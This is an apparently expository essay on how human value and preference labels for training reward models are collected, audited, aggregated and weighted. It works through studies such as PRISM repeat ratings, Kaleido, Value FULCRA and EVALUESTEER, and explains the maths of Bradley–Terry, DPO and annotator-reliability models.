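Researchers can test for carelessness more directly by asking someone the same question again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field has skipped this step, and that many of the labels developers combine or keep separate may not be preferences. They start from survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. He concluded that many had answered without having an opinion.

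Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person puts together on the spot from whatever seems important, and from a measurement artefact, which results when the person misunderstands the task or does it carelessly. They count only the remaining answers as genuine preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings in PRISM, where some people had rated the same response from the same model more than once. In 44 cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

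These numbers provide little evidence about disagreement over values, because only four of the 44 cases had moral or political content and none of those four was classified as a non-attitude. The classification also depended on whether anyone could plausibly hold a view about the content. This definition largely explains why all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes.

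The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM, or 20%, received inconsistent scores. But only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, and giving different scores to different responses isn't inconsistent. To calculate a rate for pairs with identical responses, we would also need to know how many of those pairs people scored consistently, which the paper doesn't report.

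PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 71% of cases a participant's two ratings were within 15 points, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Any one set of values seems unlikely to produce both ratings. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the average ratings for the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65. Either the wording swayed many people, or they saw a difference that the researcher did not.

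### The inconsistency ratio

Since repeated items are rare, Ghafouri and colleagues also devised a measure that works without them. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the themes on which all three models agreed. For each participant and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the person's ratings

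Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme does. Suppose someone rates five privacy prompts at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, which gives a variance of 200. If random sets of five of this person's ratings have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.25, and the person's ratings vary much less on privacy prompts than on prompts in general. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes little or no difference to how much the ratings vary, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

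Most participants had an average ratio below 1, so their ratings had some structure. The ratios formed a continuous range rather than separate clusters of good and bad annotators. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. In the statistical model, about half of the variance in the ratio was between themes and only about a tenth was between people. If this is right, developers cannot fix the problem by dismissing a few careless annotators, because the same person may have settled views on one subject and hardly any on another.

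The ratio can make careful distinctions look like inconsistency, and indifference to detail look like conviction. PluriHarms makes this problem worse because Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and severe prompts, so an attentive person should give very different ratings within a theme. If the five privacy prompts range from trivial to alarming and someone rates them 10, 10, 50, 90 and 90, the variance is 1,280 and the ratio is 1.6. Someone who rates anything about privacy at 80 without reading further has a ratio of 0.

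This also complicates Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result, that participants with below-median ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. They conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive, and that combining everyone's labels biases the result. But a person who rates nearly everything in the sensitive themes close to 100 will have both a low ratio and a high average, so filtering by the ratio might remove the people who make finer distinctions.

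Filtering annotators by the ratio changes the labels, whatever the ratio measures. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority votes by five annotators, counting a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. When they drew the five only from participants with low ratios, the majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Their headline figure of 18.6% appears to also count the 11 prompts whose verdicts changed when they used only participants with high ratios. They have not tested whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

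### Noise audits of moral labels

Researchers have also tried to find errors in value labels by looking for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) tried two methods on the Twitter and Reddit corpora and a corpus of news articles.

The first method calculates the entropy of each text's labels, which measures how widely they are spread. Entropy is zero if everyone chose the same label and highest if everyone chose a different one. Mokhberian and colleagues removed the texts with the highest entropy. This treats all disagreement as error, so it is as likely to remove a tweet that expresses several moral concerns as one that somebody labelled carelessly.

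The second method removes individual labels and can leave the rest of a text's labels in place. A language model converts each text into a point in space, with similar texts close together. For each label, a is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and b is its average distance from texts with the closest alternative label. The silhouette coefficient is

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

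If a tweet that an annotator labels "purity" has an average distance of 1.0 from other purity tweets but only 0.8 from tweets labelled "authority", the coefficient is −0.2. A low value suggests the label doesn't fit the tweet.

Mokhberian and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the majority label and compared each filtering method with removing the same amount of data at random. Removing labels with low silhouettes improved accuracy on all three corpora. Removing texts with high entropy clearly helped only on the Twitter corpus. In the news corpus, each annotator had looked for only one foundation in an article, so two people who highlighted the same sentence for different foundations appeared to disagree even though neither could have chosen the other's label. Many sentences in that corpus also had zero entropy because only one person had highlighted them.

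The improvements are weaker evidence than they seem, because Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before dividing them into training and test sets. The test set therefore lacked the difficult cases, and the classifiers would probably have scored higher even if they had learned nothing more. The comparison with random removal doesn't rule this out, since random removal leaves the test as hard as before.

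Even if silhouette scores worked perfectly, they would only show which labels are unusual for that kind of text. The Twitter corpus includes a tweet that celebrates the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray, a man in their custody. Mokhberian and colleagues say that its moral labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police. An annotator who consistently labelled such tweets "subversion", when most others chose "fairness", could lose nearly all of those labels. Mokhberian and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest adjusting the removals so that they don't fall mainly on particular groups.

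### Separating error from outlook

Suppose three annotators compare the two answers to the question about the friend's expenses. Two choose response A, the private talk, and one chooses response B, telling the manager. One possible explanation is that everybody thinks A is better, but annotators choose B by mistake 20% of the time. Another is that nobody makes mistakes, and 20% of people think B is better. The probability of two votes for A and one for B is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38%, under both explanations, so the split gives no reason to favour either. Adding annotators doesn't help, because with 100 people both explanations predict about 80 votes for A and 20 for B.

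The two explanations predict different results if the same people judge the pair again. If nobody slips, everyone will repeat their first choice. If the dissenters slipped the first time, 80% of them would choose A the second time, and 68% of all annotators (0.8² + 0.2²) would give the same answer twice.

Repeated labels can also help separate error from real disagreement when both are present. If each person mistakenly picks the option they don't prefer with probability e, the probability that they give the same answer twice is 1 − 2e(1 − e). If people repeat their answers 82% of the time, the error rate is therefore 10%. If 26% of all votes are for B, the share of people who really prefer B is (0.26 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20), or 20%. The other 6 percentage points arise because more votes are switched to B by mistake than away from it. The calculation assumes that everyone makes mistakes equally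 often and that nobody remembers their first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the two occasions.

Asking annotators the same question again doesn't catch every error, because people can be consistently mistaken. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will repeat their answers, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values when they actually interpreted the question differently. A changed answer isn't always an error either, since someone torn between loyalty and honesty might sincerely choose A one day and B another.

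Giving each person several related items helps with that problem. If the dissenter also chooses honesty over friendship in questions about a cousin's tax return or a classmate's essay, a slip is unlikely. The items have to involve the same values, though. MultiPref's annotators labelled about 225 examples each on average, but we can't learn how much a person values loyalty from their choices about necklaces and recipes.

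Written reasons can reveal misunderstandings that repetition misses. If an annotator writes that response B is better because "padding" expenses means paying them late, they have misread the question. If they write that honest colleagues shouldn't have to pay for a thief, they have understood it but disagree with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues propose interviewing 10 to 20 annotators for the same purpose, and the highlighted words in *MFTCXplain* are a short form of written reasons. But people may think of their reason only after choosing, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the preference existed beforehand.

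Background data are the least conclusive of the four. If religious annotators choose B far more often than others, random slips can't fully explain the gap, but the groups might be reading the question differently. The absence of such a pattern shows even less, because an annotator can sincerely disagree with everyone who shares his age, income and politics. In PluriHarms, people's own past ratings helped to predict their later ones, yet their recorded traits explained only a few per cent of the variance.

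Developers seldom have the data for the most useful of these tests, because the same person rarely judges the same item twice in the more widely used preference datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each could repeat 5% of them for an extra $250.

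## How can value categories be turned into a reward?

Value labels describe a response without evaluating it. To turn them into a reward, we also need a direction (whether the response supports or violates the value) and a weight (how much that matters relative to everything else in the response). A preference label contains both implicitly, because annotators weigh a response's merits when they pick it, but they don't record how.

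Developers can supply the direction and the weight in four ways.

| Method | Input | Training target | Output | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted value scores | A prompt and a response | Annotators' ratings of the response on each value | One score per value, which a formula adds up | Developers or users choose them |
| Preference pairs built from ratings | Two responses to one prompt | The response with the better ratings | An ordinary reward score, or a trained policy if developers use DPO | Whoever builds the pairs fixes them in advance |
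| Value classifier | A response or an action, and the name of a value | A label such as "supports" or "opposes" | A list of labels, which a formula turns into one number | The formula, or a list of target values |
| Written value profile | A prompt, two responses and a description of the user | Ordinary preference labels, or no further training | A choice or score for that user | The model infers them from the description |

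### Adding up value scores

A reward model can have several outputs, one for each value. Developers train each output to predict annotators' ratings of a response on that value. A formula then multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results:

reward = (weight of care × care score) + (weight of loyalty × loyalty score) + …

Suppose a user asks whether to leave his family's business because the work is making him ill. Response A tells him to put his health first and go, and scores 0.9 for care and 0.2 for loyalty. Response B suggests staying through the busy season and asking relatives to take over some of his work, and scores 0.4 for care and 0.9 for loyalty. Maria gives care a weight of 0.7 and loyalty a weight of 0.3, so the reward for response A under her weights is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Tom gives care a weight of 0.4 and loyalty a weight of 0.6.

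| Weights | Care | Loyalty | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Tom | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Average of the two | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.585 | 0.625 |

Maria and Tom agree completely about which values the responses express, but their weights give different responses the higher reward. The average favours B because Tom's margin for B (0.22) is larger than Maria's margin for A (0.14). This is a doubtful reason to side with Tom. The margins are comparable only because both sets of weights add up to 1, a convention that doesn't measure how much either of them cares about the question.

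The scores need as much attention as the weights. If developers train the loyalty output on the share of annotators who ticked "loyalty", a score of 0.9 means nine in ten annotators would notice some loyalty in the response. A passing mention of family that everyone notices would score higher than a deeply loyal answer that some annotators read as self-sacrifice. For the score to measure strength, annotators would have to rate how strongly a response supports the value, and most moral foundations datasets don't include such ratings.

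The size of the total is also arbitrary. With scores between 0 and 1 and weights that add up to 1, two rewards can differ by at most 1. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a difference of 1 into a 73% chance that someone prefers the response with the higher reward, and Maria's margin of 0.14 into only 53%. To predict people's choices, developers have to multiply the total by a constant, which they can estimate from preference labels. They can also estimate the weights from these labels instead of setting them by hand.

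A weighted sum is attractive mainly because anyone can see why a response got its reward, and can change a weight without collecting new data. But the sum leaves out every value that isn't on the list. With only care and loyalty, a response that told the user to hide the firm's debts from the bank could get as high a reward as response B. Adding honesty would help, but a fixed weight still lets enough loyalty make up for any amount of dishonesty, and many people think some wrongs can't be outweighed in this way. Reinforcement learning adds the risk that, if talk of family raises the loyalty score, the policy will learn to mention family in every answer.

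### Building preference pairs from ratings

Developers who want to keep the usual training method can turn the ratings into preference pairs. Under Maria's weights, response A is chosen and B is rejected, while Tom's weights reverse the pair. An ordinary reward model can then learn from many such pairs, without separate value scores.

This is convenient, but it fixes the weights in the data. If the developers later decide that loyalty should count for less, they have to rebuild the pairs and train again. A pair also doesn't record how large the difference was, so scores of 0.69 to 0.55 produce the same label as scores of 0.95 to 0.05. Developers can reduce this loss of information by leaving out pairs with close scores, but that removes the cases where values conflict most closely.

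*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds separate pairs of responses for each of Schwartz's values, with a positive example that strongly expresses the value and a negative one that does not. The researchers used these pairs for DPO, so they did not train a separate reward model. They also used short versions of the pairs for activation steering, which measures how a model's internal state differs between the two kinds of response and adds that difference while the model writes. To steer the model towards several values, they added the difference for each one.

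Pairs like these always treat more of a value as better, but they don't determine how to weight different values. If a user selects both care and loyalty, something still has to determine how much each one counts when they conflict. The two responses in a pair should also differ as little as possible in other ways. If the loyal responses are usually longer, a model can fit the pairs by learning to favour length.

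### Kaleido's verdicts

A value classifier predicts value labels for new text. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Kaleido, a model trained on ValuePrism that scores a value's direction and importance separately. For a given action, Kaleido generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties, then filters out the irrelevant and repetitive ones. It scores each remaining item's relevance and predicts its valence, meaning whether the item supports the action, opposes it, or could do either.

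Whether a value supports or opposes an action depends on the details of the action. In one of the paper's examples, consent could support or oppose "Leticia kisses Marco" but opposes it once the description adds that he doesn't agree. Health hardly matters until the description says that Marco is sick. A developer who assigned each value a fixed direction would miss this.

Sorensen and colleagues mainly wanted to describe the values at stake, but they also showed how to combine them into a verdict:

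verdict on an action = sum of (relevance × valence) over all the values, rights and duties

Suppose the action is not reporting a friend who pads his expenses, and support counts as +1 and opposition as −1. If friendship supports the action with a relevance of 0.9, and the duty of honesty and the company's right to its money oppose it with relevances of 0.8 and 0.6, the verdict is 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.5, which is against keeping quiet. Users can give any item a weight of zero, so someone who doesn't care about the company's right would get 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, which favors keeping quiet.

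This formula uses relevance as a weight, and that is its weakest point. Even a perfect relevance score would not determine how much a value should count, and ValuePrism contains no human judgements of how important each value is. The researchers trained Kaleido to score relevance by contrasting the values GPT-4 had generated for a situation with values it had generated for other situations. They acknowledge that the score is therefore closer to a prediction of what GPT-4 would mention. When they asked 18 people about each of 700 items, the correlation between Kaleido's relevance score and the share of people who found the item relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size. Valence was much more reliable, with people accepting about 92% of the labels from the versions with 3 and 11 billion parameters.

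Sorensen and colleagues compared Kaleido's verdicts with human moral judgements from four datasets. On two of them, the verdicts matched about 75% and 78% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored about 50%. On the other two, Kaleido barely beat that baseline. For Social Chemistry, the collection of everyday rules of thumb, it scored 48% against 47%. A simple statistical correction of the verdicts, fitted to human judgements, raised this to 63%, so the model's output contained useful information that the formula had combined badly. Delphi, an earlier model trained directly on such judgements, still did better on all four datasets, scoring between 78% and 87%.

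A verdict near zero is also ambiguous, because it may mean that little is at stake or that strong considerations cancel out, as friendship and honesty nearly do above. Sorensen and colleagues found that they could partly distinguish these cases by how spread out the model's predictions were. Situations with more mixed predictions were more likely to have been classified by other researchers as ambiguous or controversial. A reward model that passes on only the final number loses this information.

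This study did not use the verdicts to train a policy. To do that, a developer would first have to work out which action a response recommends, because Kaleido assesses actions.

### Distance from a target

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) labels responses directly. Its data contain two responses to each of 2,500 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers. Each response has a label for each of Schwartz's ten basic values, showing whether it supports the value (+1), opposes it (−1) or has no clear connection with it (0). GPT-4 labelled each response five times, with differently worded instructions, and a majority vote combined the results. Where the five versions disagreed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology made the final decision.

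One question is how much hitmen cost. A response that warns the user and offers help got +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. One that quotes prices got −1 for conformity and security, but +1 for achievement because it completes the task. The +1 means only that the response supports achievement, which few people would want to reward here.

The reward in this scheme depends on the distance between a response's ten labels and a list of target values. Yao and colleagues propose training the policy to minimize this distance. Suppose the target is +1 for conformity, security, benevolence and achievement, and 0 for everything else. The warning differs from the target by 1 on a single value, so its distance is 1. The price list differs by 2 on conformity, 2 on security and 1 on benevolence, so its distance is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, and the warning gets the higher reward.

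A weighted sum always gives more reward for more of a positively weighted value, while a reward based on distance from a target list penalises a response that goes past the target. This could stop a policy from piling on expressions of loyalty, but it also rewards the policy for bringing in values that have nothing to do with the question. If a user's target includes pleasure, an answer about tax returns gets closer to the target by describing them as enjoyable.

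Yao and colleagues suggest taking the target from experts, a national survey, or a questionnaire that the user fills in. All three options assume that people's general values carry over to particular answers, but someone may rate security highly in a questionnaire and still want frank advice about a risky climb.

Yao and colleagues automated the labelling by training an evaluator that predicts the label from the question, the response and the definition of one value. They say it "could serve as the reward model", but they don't test this in the 2023 paper. The best version, built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, predicted 83% of the labels correctly. Stimulation and hedonism inflate that average, with 94% accuracy each. Both seldom appear in the data, so always predicting "no connection" would probably have done about as well. Accuracy was only 63% for benevolence and 72% for security,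 which appear often and largely separate safe responses from unsafe ones. A policy trained on this evaluator would therefore get much of its reward from the labels that the evaluator predicts worst.

The researchers also used the evaluator to compare five language models, and it agreed with an existing reward model about which were safest. Comparing models is much easier than scoring single responses, because errors tend to average out over 500 questions.

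### Auditing existing preference data

Researchers can also apply a value classifier to data that developers already use. To find out which values such data contains, Obi, Pant and colleagues (*Value Imprint*, 2024) selected 120 articles, mostly from philosophy and ethics journals, and grouped the values discussed in them into seven categories. "Information seeking" covers facts for immediate use, such as where to get a flu vaccination, and "wisdom and knowledge" covers learning for deeper understanding. The other five are duty, civility, empathy, well-being, and justice and rights.

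Five annotators then labelled 6,501 texts from a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless models, choosing one dominant value for each text. They had discussed the categories at length beforehand, and they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 in a test on 200 texts. Obi and colleagues used the labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.63 for empathy to 0.88 for justice and rights, and people accepted 84% of the 500 labels they checked.

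The researchers ran the classifier on all of Anthropic's dataset and on two others: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which contain answers to questions, and Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers.

| Data | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chosen responses | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| Anthropic, rejected responses | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
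| WebGPT | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that information-related values dominate all three datasets, while values such as justice and well-being are scarce. The two information categories together make up 66% to 93% of each dataset, though information seeking ranks only third in WebGPT. They worry, plausibly, that a model trained on so few examples about justice will handle such cases poorly.

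However, we can't tell from these shares which values the data would teach a reward model to favour. A reward model learns from the difference between the chosen and the rejected response, and in Anthropic's data the two have almost identical shares. This is probably because the classifier was given the user's request along with the response, so its label mostly reflects the conversation's topic. Its input was also limited to 128 tokens (word fragments) of each text, which in a long conversation could cut off the final reply, where the chosen and rejected versions differ. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues classified only one of the two answers to each question, and Alpaca GPT-4 has only one output for each instruction, so the results for these datasets don't compare responses.

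The labels also don't show whether a response upholds or violates a value. In one conversation from Anthropic's data, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen response suggests renaming women "Wombo". Obi and colleagues counted this response under civility and tolerance, though they noted that it is unethical. A developer who saw that a large share of the chosen responses fell under this category could not tell whether those responses were civil.

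A more informative audit would label the two responses in each pair separately from the prompt, record whether each one supports or violates the value, and count how often annotators chose the response that supports it. Even then, a correlation between civility and being chosen could have another cause, such as length.

### Giving the reward model a written profile

Developers can describe a person's values in words rather than numbers and include the description in the reward model's input. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. Each test item contains a user's question, two responses and a profile of the user, and the model must pick the response the user would prefer.

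The profiles come from real answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. Ghate and colleagues used ten of its questions to place respondents on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise quality of life and participation. They chose 18 respondents with different combinations of values and turned each respondent's survey answers into about 200 short statements, such as "God is not important in my life". They then combined each respondent's statements with 16 sets of style preferences, for instance for concise, warm or confident answers, to make 288 profiles.

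Ghate and colleagues used 24 PRISM prompts that matched survey topics as questions. GPT-4o wrote responses that leaned towards opposite answers to the survey question, then rewrote them in different styles. Unlike ordinary preference data, this gave each profile a known correct choice and varied value and style independently. They ran 165,888 comparisons in total on six models, two of which were trained reward models and four of which were general language models instructed to act as judges.

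With only the relevant statements from the profile, the best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time. With the full profile, none did better than about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The 99% is partly due to the design, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had answered perfectly when given just the relevant statements. The comparison still shows that the models' difficulty was in finding the relevant statement among 200 others and acting on it. Instructing GPT-4.1 Mini to reason step by step before choosing improved its accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points when the profile contained values, but the same instruction did not help two of the other judges.

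The models also gave style more weight than values. Ghate and colleagues tested cases in which one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, without specifying which mattered more. The models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The profiles contained far more statements about values than about style, which might have made the values harder to use, but the models still favored style when the researchers repeated the test with four statements of each kind. A developer who supplies a profile and leaves the model to infer the weights may therefore get a model that adjusts its tone to the user but expresses much the same opinions whatever the user's values.

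Without any profile, all six models leaned towards secular values and more moderately towards self-expression. They tended to choose responses that gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority. They differed more on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Some of this may come from the language model that developers start with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) found this for other values.

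The strength of the secular lean depends on what counts as a secular response. In Ghate and colleagues' example, the question is "Should I believe in God?" The response for the secular user calls belief a personal decision, describes the comfort that some people find in faith, and lists other sources of meaning. The response for the religious user mostly praises faith. A model that chose the first response might just favour balanced answers. Ghate and colleagues note a similar problem with abortion, where the less suitable response was sometimes just more neutral. The results therefore show that religious users would often get a response they like less, but are weaker evidence that the models favour a secular outlook itself.

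The test measures only choices between pairs of finished responses, all generated by one language model. Real users' preferences are also less consistent. Someone who says in a survey that family is very important may not want to hear about family when asking for career advice.

### Training directly on value labels

Reward models trained directly on people's moral or value labels still appear to be rare in 2026. Obi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that others use their labels to train such models. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists at least eight related methods from 2025 and 2026, including ones that select values automatically or match them to demographic groups. But a method can steer a language model towards a value without training a reward model on labels for it, as activation steering does.

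Developers can also write a moral reward as a formula. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers rewarded language models for following either a duty-based or a utilitarian standard in repeated games. The models learned moral strategies, gave up selfish ones, and carried the moral strategies into other environments. In a game, a program can calculate the reward by checking whether a player broke a rule or adding up what everyone gained, but it can't do that for advice about a sick man's family business. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) argues that existing reward methods, including those designed around core human values, ultimately depend on labels from people or from language models that imitate them.

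## What does a standard reward model learn when labels conflict?

Suppose five annotators compare the two answers to the question about the friend's padded expenses. Three prefer response A, which recommends a private talk, and two prefer response B, which recommends telling the manager. A standard reward model trains on pairs in which one response is marked as better, so the developer first has to turn the split into training data.

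| Rule | Training data left from the 3–2 split |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | One pair in which A wins |
| Unanimous pairs only | Nothing |
| One random label | One pair, in which A wins with probability 60% and B with probability 40% |
| Soft label | One pair with a target of 0.6 for A |
| All five labels | Five copies of the pair, three in which A wins and two in which B wins |

After a majority vote, the pair looks the same as one on which all five annotators agreed. The random label is what a developer gets by hiring one annotator per pair. Zhang and colleagues note in their study of diverging preferences that earlier public datasets either had a single annotator per pair or merged several annotators' labels into one.

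### From vote shares to score gaps

The Bradley–Terry formula determines what a reward model learns from each version of the data. Let p be the share of labels for A, d the score of A minus the score of B, and s the probability of choosing A that the formula gives for this gap, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The average loss over the labels is

loss = −p × log(s) − (1 − p) × log(1 − s)

As d increases, the loss changes at the rate s − p. Training therefore widens the gap while the model's probability is below the annotators' share, and narrows it when the probability is above that share. It settles where s equals p, which gives

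d = log(p / (1 − p))

For the 3–2 split, p is 0.6 and the best gap is log(1.5), or 0.41. If every label favours A, p is 1, and s can approach 1 but never reach it, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. A gap of 3 leaves a loss of 0.049, and a gap of 6 leaves 0.0025. Majority vote turns the 3–2 split into this case, so training pushes the gap up without limit. With all five labels, a gap of 3 would give an average loss of 1.25, compared with 0.67 at the best gap, because the loss on the two votes for B is large.

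In practice no gap becomes infinite, because developers stop training after a few passes through the data and the same network has to score thousands of other pairs, including similar ones on which the vote went the other way. Suppose the data contain many questions like the one about the expenses, 60% of people would side with the friend on each, and five randomly chosen people label each pair. If the network gives all these pairs the same gap, the best gap depends on the rule as follows.

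| Rule | Share of training labels that side with the friend | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68% | 0.77 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 88% | 2.03 |
| One random label, soft label or all five labels | 60% | 0.41 |

Keeping only unanimous pairs exaggerates the majority preference most. Five people agree by chance on about 9% of these pairs, and when they do, they usually agree on the more popular side. A developer who uses this rule to get clean data removes most of the divided pairs and misrepresents how people divide on the rest. Majority vote exaggerates less, but paying for more annotators makes the reward model more extreme without making it more accurate about how people divide. With 101 people per pair, about 98% of majority votes would favor the friend, and the best gap would be nearly 4.

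One randomly chosen label per pair gives the right gap on average, though with more noise. For a fixed budget, a reward model may learn more from five pairs with one label each than from one pair with five labels, because the five pairs cover more text. But with only one label per pair, the developer can't tell which pairs people disagree about.

### Why soft labels and repeated labels are equivalent

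The loss for all five labels is −3 × log(s) − 2 × log(1 − s), which is five times the loss for a soft label of 0.6, so both have their minimum at the same gap. If every pair has five labels, the factor of five only makes the training steps larger, and the developer can cancel it by lowering the learning rate. If the number of annotators varies, as in HelpSteer2, using every label gives pairs with more annotators more influence. Soft labels give each pair the same influence but treat a share from three people as being as reliable as one from five.

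Neither format records why the annotators split. All five might be torn between loyalty and honesty, each choosing A 60% of the time. Or three might be certain that one should never inform on a friend, and the other two equally certain that one must. Both groups give A 60% of their labels on average, so they produce the same loss and the same gap between scores. A developer might reasonably want different behaviour in the two cases, perhaps a tentative recommendation for the torn group and an account of both views for the divided one, but can't distinguish the cases from the score gap.

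An accurate reward gap also doesn't make the policy as divided as the annotators. In the optimal policy from which DPO is derived, the ratio between the probabilities of A and B is the starting model's ratio multiplied by exp(d/β), where d is the reward gap. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the ratio by about 58. If A and B were the only possible responses and the starting model were equally likely to write either, the policy would write A 98% of the time. It would match the annotators' 60% only if β were 1. Soft labels therefore help the reward model represent a narrow majority, but policy training can still produce a model that almost always gives the majority's answer.

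### Estimating who is reliable

All five rules treat the annotators as equals. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that weights annotators by their estimated reliability. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for boredom, engagement and similar states, used this method. It first estimates the most likely label for each item from everyone's labels, for instance by majority vote. It then calculates how often each annotator departs from those estimates, and estimates the labels again, taking the error rates into account. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

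For each possible answer, the method multiplies how common the answer is by each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave if that answer were true. Suppose three annotators who are right 60% of the time chose A, and two who are right 90% of the time chose B. If A and B are equally common, the first factor cancels, and the remaining factors multiply to 0.6³ × 0.1² = 0.00216 for A and 0.4³ × 0.9² = 0.05184 for B. The probability that A is the true answer is therefore 0.00216 / (0.00216 + 0.05184), or 4%, even though three of the five annotators chose it.

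The method keeps a separate error rate for each combination of true and given label, so it can detect that an annotator applies the label "fairness" too often but recognises loyalty well. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several annotators label the same items and probably have their own systematic biases. The method would suit a project in which annotators apply written criteria for what counts as an appeal to loyalty.

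This method suits preferences badly because it assumes that every item has one true answer. It also assumes that annotators err independently. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) sets out a further assumption, that a person's chance of confusing one label with another is the same for every item. If the three annotators side with the friend on every question of this kind and the other two always side with the employer, majority vote makes the friend's side the first estimate for all of these questions. The method then calculates that the three are always right and the other two always wrong, and later rounds don't change this. The training data show no disagreement, and two people with a consistent moral view are recorded as the least reliable annotators in the project.

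A later method, GLAD, adds a number for how easy each item is. The probability that an annotator labels it correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × ease))

When an item's ease is close to zero, even able annotators do little better than guessing. GLAD can therefore attribute disagreement to the item instead of the annotators, but it still treats the question about the expenses as a hard question with a correct answer.

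Developers can also start the estimation from labels they trust. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 human labels when it combined two language models' classifications of code comments. On a moral question, developers who write the trusted labels decide in advance which side is right, and the method then rates annotators by how well they match the developers' view.

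### When one annotator's tag is enough

A text can have several value labels at once, so annotators may differ without contradicting each other. One may notice loyalty in a response where another notices only care. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives a text a label if at least one annotator chose it. Mformer is a set of five classifiers, one for each moral foundation, trained on 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from news articles.

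In one tweet, the writer claims that someone is engineering a race war in America. One annotator labelled it "harm", another "care" and "fairness", and the third "harm". Nguyen and colleagues merged each virtue with its vice, such as care with harm, so the tweet has three votes for the care foundation and one for fairness. Their rule keeps both labels, while a majority vote would keep only care.

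They argue that people label moral content by intuition and are more likely to miss a foundation than to see one that isn't there. They also wanted a larger training set than a majority rule would have left them. The first argument is plausible, but whether it justifies the rule depends on how rare the value is. Suppose three annotators read 1,000 responses, of which 100 really appeal to loyalty. Each annotator notices a real appeal 60% of the time and wrongly tags 5% of the other responses.

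| Rule | Real appeals found | False labels | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tag is enough | 94 | 128 | 42% |
| At least two of three | 65 | 7 | 91% |

Most of the loyalty labels under the one-tag rule are wrong, even though each annotator is, as Nguyen and colleagues suppose, far more likely to miss an appeal than to invent one. Nine times as many responses lack an appeal to loyalty as contain one, so even a low rate of false tags produces many false labels. If half the responses appealed to loyalty, the rule would give 468 correct labels and 71 false ones, which many developers would accept. False labels also increase with the number of annotators, so texts with more annotators will appear to have more values.

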